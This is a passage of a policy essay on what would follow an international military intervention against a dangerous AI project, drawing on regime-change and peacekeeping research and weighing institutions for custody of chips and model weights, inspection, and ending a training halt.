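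Bremer's defenders say there was no army left to dissolve. Most soldiers had gone home during the invasion, and Shia conscripts might have refused to serve again under mostly Sunni officers. That may be so, but the occupiers could have recalled selected units. They also offered the dismissed soldiers no pay at first, and agreed to monthly payments only after weeks of protests. Some former officers joined the insurgency that grew over the summer.

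By 2006 Sunni and Shia groups were fighting a civil war. More than 100,000 civilians died violently before American troops left in 2011. In 2014 the Islamic State, whose commanders included former officers of Saddam's army, captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. Iraq's new institutions nevertheless survived. The country has held regular parliamentary elections since 2005, and prime ministers have given up office peacefully.

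### How many troops it takes to govern

RAND's researchers compared operations by counting foreign soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. Dobbins and colleagues give these peak levels:

| Operation | Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Germany (1945) | 101 |
| Kosovo (2000) | 20 |
| Bosnia (1995) | 19 |
| Iraq (2003) | 7 |
| Afghanistan (2004) | 1 |

Excluding the extremes of Germany and Afghanistan, operations that imposed peace by force averaged 13 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in their first year. Iraq, with about 25 million people, would have needed 325,000 foreign troops to match that average and 500,000 to match Kosovo's rate. It had about 175,000 at the peak, and a force no larger than that had defeated Saddam's army in three weeks. A month before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the occupation would take several hundred thousand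 soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly dismissed his estimate.

Police were even scarcer. Kosovo had 4,600 international police officers, and The Wilson Quarterly's *A Formula for Iraq* calculates that Iraq would have needed 53,000 for the same protection. Dobbins and colleagues put the number at 60,000, far more than all the international police then serving worldwide. Money was less of a problem. Aid to Kosovo in its first two years came to $814 per inhabitant. The same rate in Iraq would have come to about $20 billion, and the Bush administration asked for $21 billion.

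Libya had about six million people in 2011. At the average of 13 foreign troops per 1,000 people, it would have needed a force of 78,000. Dobbins and colleagues estimate that each soldier in a mainly Western force costs about $200,000 a year in 2006 prices, so the force would have cost nearly $16 billion a year. The United States spent roughly $1 billion on the whole air campaign.

These calculations make the average look more precise than it is. The figure of 13 is an average of what governments sent, not a tested minimum, and it includes Somalia and Iraq, where things went badly. Missions can also need fewer soldiers when the local parties consent. UN missions succeeded in Mozambique and El Salvador with one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants or fewer, because the two sides were exhausted and wanted a settlement. Japan needed fewer troops than Kosovo because its government had surrendered and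 cooperated.

Larger forces have also suffered fewer losses. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003) counted no American combat deaths after the fighting ended in Germany, Japan, Bosnia or Kosovo, but 43 in Somalia and 30 in Afghanistan by 2003. RAND Review (2005) reports much higher casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan than in the Balkans, which had far more troops relative to the population. This must be partly because the enemy had given up in Germany, Japan, Bosnia and Kosovo. The 2003 study suggests that a quick victory with little bloodshed can make the aftermath harder, because the losing side still has the means and the will to fight. It adds that a transition to democracy takes at least five years, and that leaving early ensures failure, though staying long doesn't guarantee success.

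### What the statistics can show

Kosovo, Libya and Iraq are too few cases to show how often imposed regime change goes wrong, but Downes (2023) collected every case from the past two centuries in *Catastrophic Success*. More than 40 percent of the states concerned had a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an extract from one of Downes's essays.

For comparison, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. That works out to just under a 2 percent chance per country per year, or roughly one in six over ten years. Regime change therefore appears to more than double the risk, although the two studies cover different periods.

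Downes explains the pattern partly by what happens to the defeated army. If it breaks up, thousands of men with weapons and no income are free to rebel, as in Iraq. The new leader also has to satisfy both the foreign government that installed him and the people he rules, and pleasing one may provoke the other. Laurent Kabila took power in the Congo in 1997 with Rwanda's help, expelled Rwandan troops the next year to strengthen his position at home, and soon faced a second Rwandan invasion. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke studied the Congo wars and a new dataset and found that imposed regime change damages relations with the intervening state more often than it improves them.

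Regime change doesn't usually produce democracy either. *Forced to Be Free?*, by Monten and Downes, examined 70 regime changes in the twentieth century and found that sponsoring elections and similar reforms was not enough to make a country democratic. Interveners rarely succeeded unless the country was already economically developed and fairly homogeneous, and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan had these advantages. Iraq and Libya were far more divided, and Libya had almost no experience of elected government.

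A selection effect complicates this evidence, because governments don't choose their targets at random. Downes and Monten write in a policy brief for the Belfer Center that weak or poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic. Such states are also more prone to civil war. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the targets would have had a 30 percent chance of civil war within ten years without intervention. Regime change would then have added only about 10 percentage points, not the 24 or so that a comparison with an average country suggests. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing targets with similar states that nobody attacked, but they can't measure everything that led interveners to choose one state over another.

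Selection can also hide a benefit. Peacekeepers tend to go to the most difficult conflicts, so simply comparing conflicts with and without them makes them look useless. Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half once she allowed for how difficult each case was.

Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from 124 civil wars since 1944. Under their stricter test, peacebuilding succeeded if, two years after the war, fighting had not resumed, there was little other violence and the country had at least some political freedom. Roughly a third of the cases passed. Success was less likely after wars with many deaths and several factions, and more likely where the country had more resources of its own. They also estimated that UN missions improved the odds considerably when they rebuilt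 institutions as well as monitoring a ceasefire. But in 2007 Gary King and Langche Zeng showed that this estimate changed a lot with small changes to the statistical model, because few of the countries without such missions resembled those that had them.

A paper from the Istituto Affari Internazionali argues that multinational interventions have done more good than harm overall, and lists Namibia, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and East Timor among the countries living in peace. This is consistent with Downes, because most of the missions on the paper's list had the consent of the main parties and were not sent to replace a government.

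### When the target is a data centre

A coalition that destroyed a data centre would not need to govern the target country. Its police would still be working, so the coalition would not have to supply 13 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor left the government in place and caused no disorder. The figures for regime change are therefore a poor forecast of what would follow a single strike.

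These cases become more relevant if the strike doesn't fully succeed. If the coalition suspected that copies of the weights had survived, it would want to search for them, and the government it had just bombed would probably refuse. Some members might then conclude that only a different government would let them in. The conflict with Iran has already followed part of this pattern, growing from the strikes of June 2025 into a much larger war eight months later. A mission can also grow when nobody planned a war. In Somalia, according to RAND, the American operation of 1992 began as humanitarian support, turned into peacekeeping and then descended into counterinsurgency.

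The ban on regime change in MIRI's Article XII would help. But Resolution 1973 also had a limited purpose and banned occupation, and the coalition in Libya still fought until Gaddafi fell. It decided for itself when civilians were safe, just as a state acting under Article XII could decide for itself when the threat had abated.

Coalition action can provoke retaliation even if the target's government survives. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in two neighbouring states in 2026, so countries that merely host a coalition member's computers could be hit. A government asked to hand over its chips will want to know what protects it afterwards. The United States could point to a treaty or a promise, but a reluctant government would remember that Gaddafi had received assurances too.

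If an intervention brought down a government that held a dangerous model, the model might spread as Libya's weapons did. The guards and engineers would lose their pay, and some of them would have access to the weights. Before the attack the coalition would have known who had the model, but afterwards it might have to search for copies in several countries, without a local government to help.

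## What would have to govern AI after an intervention

A coalition that has destroyed or seized an AI project still has to keep anyone from rebuilding it. This work is mostly administrative and could last for decades. No international body does it for AI today. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but they wrote it for states that had agreed to halt, and parts of it don't fit the aftermath of an attack.

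### The work that begins the next day

Seven tasks would need an owner:

- Counting and guarding chips. An air strike leaves some chips wrecked, some repairable and some missing. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, and governments could buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them. Each government would keep a register of large clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved.
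- Custody of weights. Investigators need a copy of a captured model to find out what it could do, but whoever holds that copy has the capability the coalition fought to remove. The custodians could encrypt one copy and divide the key among several states, so that none could open it alone.
- Inspecting research. Each government would need an agency to punish forbidden work and to give researchers a secure place to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese auditors could sit inside the riskiest organisations.
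- Work for specialists. Engineers who lose their jobs can sell what they know.
- Services for people who lost access. Hospitals and businesses may have depended on the same data centre. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that members can buy if their normal supply fails, and a coalition could similarly reserve computers to run approved models.
- A limit on the coalition's own AI work. If its members went on training larger models, other governments would conclude that they had simply attacked a competitor.
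- A way back for the target. Members of the treaty could buy AI chips fairly freely, so joining would restore a defeated state's supply. Chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would first judge whether the buyer might later leave. A government they had recently bombed would probably fail that test for years.

The draft treaty covers chips and research thoroughly. It has no rules for holding a captured model, because it is meant to stop training before a dangerous model exists. It also has no rules for a state returning after an attack, though its rules for leaving are detailed.

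### Paying for disarmament

The best precedent for finding work for specialists began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the government spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's consent. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia.

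The Nunn-Lugar programme led to the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a sign that incentives, alongside penalties, can help keep experts out of forbidden research.

MIRI proposes similar placements for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. The cost looks manageable, because a coalition that paid each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year would spend $5 billion a year, about the cost of a large data centre.

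Consent would be harder to get after an air strike. Russia accepted American help because it was short of money. Once it was richer, it let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and left the science centre two years later. A government that had lost a data centre to an air strike might forbid its engineers to work for the attackers, and the engineers might not want to. The Nunn-Lugar programme is therefore a better model for a state that has collapsed or has agreed to give up its project. When Ukraine disarmed, it received aid and a promise from Russia to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, so the next state to disarm may ask for more than money.

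### Who disarms first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from the uranium mines onwards. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had about nine. It would give them up in stages, but only once the authority was working. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

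The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with disarmament before controls. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty requiring states to destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and he refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

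The Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan made sense, even though Stalin was already building an atomic bomb and might have rejected any plan that put inspectors in his factories. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs and could stop the process at any stage. The United States would also have lost little by giving up its veto in 1946, when most UN members usually voted with it.

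A coalition that had bombed a rival's data centre would be in the American position, still holding its own computers while asking others to admit inspectors. Members could make this easier to accept by registering their own clusters on the same day and with the same inspectors as everyone else. The two sides could also seal their chips in stages. If each sealed a tenth at a time, a side that kept its word while the other cheated would be only a tenth behind when it found out.

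### Three possible institutions

Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues give a veto to both the United States and China. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which extends MAIM, proposes a second design, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources that would gather most frontier computing in a few guarded sites, develop AI there and let member states use the results. The third design copies the IAEA.

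| | US-China council with a technical body | Compute-controlling organisation | Agency on the IAEA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Both powers must agree | Strong executive, with larger majorities for harsher penalties | 35-member board, mostly by simple majority, with no veto |
| Inspection | Permanent at large clusters, plus up to 20 short-notice visits per country each year | Continuous monitoring of what AI systems do at its sites | Declared sites, with wider access where the state has agreed to it |
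| Enforcement | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, force by members | Loss of access to models, then to computing; members can switch off or attack sites | Referral to the Security Council |
| Safeguards against capture | Each power can block the other; the director serves at most eight years | Fixed terms, limits on the organisation's own use of AI, and a minority's right to force a pause | No single state controls the board, and the agency has no AI of its own |

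In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately tighten the limits on training or cluster size for 30 days, after which both powers would have to approve the change. Taiwan, which China claims, could take part without signing. Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for its chip factories.

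This design protects the two powers from each other much better than it protects everyone else from them. The two powers would fund the technical body, appoint its director and receive everything its inspectors learned. They could also amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. Other members could recommend changes but would have no vote.

The organisation that controls compute would find it easier to take custody of weights and provide replacement services, since it would already hold models and run them for its members. It could divide computing time partly by population and need. Roughly 30 percent of members could switch off a dangerous project, so a few large states couldn't protect one. But in an organisation with 20 members, six could shut down a safe project to extract concessions.

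Anyone who captured this organisation would control most of the world's frontier computing. As a last safeguard, the sites would be built far from cities so that member states could bomb them. But an air strike would not recover weights that somebody had already copied.

The IAEA is the most familiar model for governing AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts it and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that an AI agency could start small, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it.

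The IAEA's powers are weaker than its membership suggests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the states of greatest concern can decline the most intrusive inspections, and that a permanent member of the Security Council can protect an ally from punishment. In June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to three that Iran had breached its obligations, years after the violations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can ask for a special inspection when it lacks information. North Korea refused such a request in 1993. The same paper notes that governments, not the IAEA, run export controls, and warns that AI companies might gain too much influence over an agency meant to oversee them.

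Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has a comparable measure of what an AI model can do. An AI agency could count chips, which is probably the task best suited to the IAEA's approach.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), many writers would combine features of several institutions. That looks sensible after an intervention too. An agency with wide membership could count chips and publish the results, a small council could decide on penalties, and a separate custodian could hold the model weights. These bodies might obstruct one another, but nobody could take over the whole system by capturing just one.

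### Who decides that the halt is over

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, with a record of success going back years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI;
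- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models;
- a single, cautious development project under global monitoring.

Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft gives no test for any of the four conditions and doesn't name anyone to certify that they have been met. Since the council has to approve any lasting change to the limits, the United States and China would decide in practice, and either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

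The first two conditions have a deeper problem. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the halt forbids. Researchers might succeed for 20 years with weaker systems and still not know whether their methods would work on an ASI. The monitored project could find out by building slightly stronger systems one at a time, but the halt would then have to end, at least for that project, before anyone could certify that ending it was safe.

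Nobody would be neutral about when to end the restrictions. Companies would profit from an early end, inspectors would lose their jobs when the restrictions ended, and a country that was behind in AI might prefer to wait. The coalition could require two approvals, one from a scientific panel that publishes its dissenting opinions and one from governments. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants humanity as a whole to make such a decision. The nearest existing procedure is a vote in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote regardless of its population.

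A halt could also end if leaders lost confidence in it. Scher and colleagues accept that a government might one day weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building ASI itself.

### The overhang

Chips and better methods can accumulate while training is forbidden, and the resulting overhang could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. The size of the overhang depends on what else the coalition freezes. Effective compute is the amount of computing available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Suppose the available hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Without limits on either, effective compute multiplies by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 each year, and after three years it is 7.5³, or about 420, times what it was.

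| What continues during a three-year halt on training | Effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Hardware growth and research | about 420 times higher |
| Hardware growth only | about 16 times higher |
| Research only | 27 times higher |
| Neither | unchanged |

Effective compute would have grown about as much without the halt, but developers would have passed through many intermediate models and could have noticed problems in one before building the next. If the limits ended suddenly, developers could skip those models.

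The coalition could release the overhang gradually. A 420-fold increase is just under nine doublings, so if inspectors took six months to test models after each doubling, the release would last about four and a half years. Because each operation would now achieve 27 times as much, the coalition would first have to cut the ceiling on the number of operations to one twenty-seventh of its previous level to begin at the old level of capability.

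The draft treaty aims for the last row of the table. It restricts research on training methods and on better chips, and lets the council cap annual chip production. Even slow growth would still add up over a long halt. If methods improved by 20 percent a year despite the restrictions and the stock of chips grew by 10 percent a year, effective compute would be 2.3 times higher after three years and about 260 times higher after 20.

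Stored chips also shorten the breakout time of a state that abandons the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still propose keeping the chips, because people could go on using existing AI systems and because they think inspectors could monitor the hardware. That is reasonable if the inspections work, but a coalition that had just fought a war over those chips might not want to rely on inspections.

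### Authoritarian control and a frozen lead

A body that watches chips, training runs and researchers could help governments control much else. Under the draft, officials could monitor where people who once did restricted research now work, and report their findings to the United States and China. A government could use the same records against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

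Their main reply is that ASI could give a handful of people far more power than any inspectorate. They also point out that democracies already have similar powers. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, and government inspectors work permanently in nuclear power plants. They propose narrow powers, openness and control by several states as safeguards.

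The precedents are only partly reassuring. Until 1996, the United States treated encryption as a military good, which held back private use of a technology that now protects online payments.

How intrusive the system becomes also depends on how well it works. Inspecting large data centres affects few people. If training methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. Restricting the work of a few thousand researchers could therefore spare everyone else much closer surveillance, provided the restrictions worked.

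Other countries could object that the halt would preserve the American and Chinese lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them a reason to worry, because it recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons. An AI halt would be fairer in one respect, because the training ceiling would bind the leaders too. Brazil would be allowed to train a new model as large as any new American one.

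But American and Chinese companies would keep the larger models they had already trained and most of the chips to run them. Other members couldn't buy chipmaking machines without both governments' consent. MIRI proposes compensating them with access to the coalition's computers, technical help for poorer countries and a smaller share of the costs. These benefits are real, but a country that depends on them could lose them in a dispute with Washington or Beijing. A guaranteed share of computing that neither government could withdraw alone would be better.

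### Whether the institution has to come first

Governments can set up international bodies faster than they set up the IAEA, which began work in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece, gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. The European Coal and Steel Community, the model for the compute-controlling organisation, took 27 months from the French proposal to its first working institutions. But both of these bodies had willing members, and neither had to take charge of a dangerous technology immediately.

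Securing model weights is urgent because an owner can copy them abroad in hours, and a custodian who arrives a year later may be too late. Counting chips is nearly as urgent. Scher and colleagues plan to identify the largest clusters and start monitoring them on the first day of their agreement, but this assumes that governments have already located the clusters and trained the staff. Governments can wait a few weeks to start paying specialists and years to set rules for ending a long halt.

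If a coalition required the complete institution to exist before it acted, any government that could delay the negotiations could also delay the action. States facing an immediate danger would probably act without it. A more realistic minimum would be a signed agreement on who holds the weights, a trained inspection team, a secure place for seized chips, money for salaries and published terms on which the target can return.

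Current proposals would supply only some of the governance needed after an intervention. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The Call for Control proposes an institution that might also help with verification. Neither proposal covers custody of chips or weights.

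A government that expected to be the target might see these preparations as plans for an attack. The coalition could make them less threatening by offering the same team to any country that wanted help with its own dangerous system. That would also give the inspectors some practice with a willing host.
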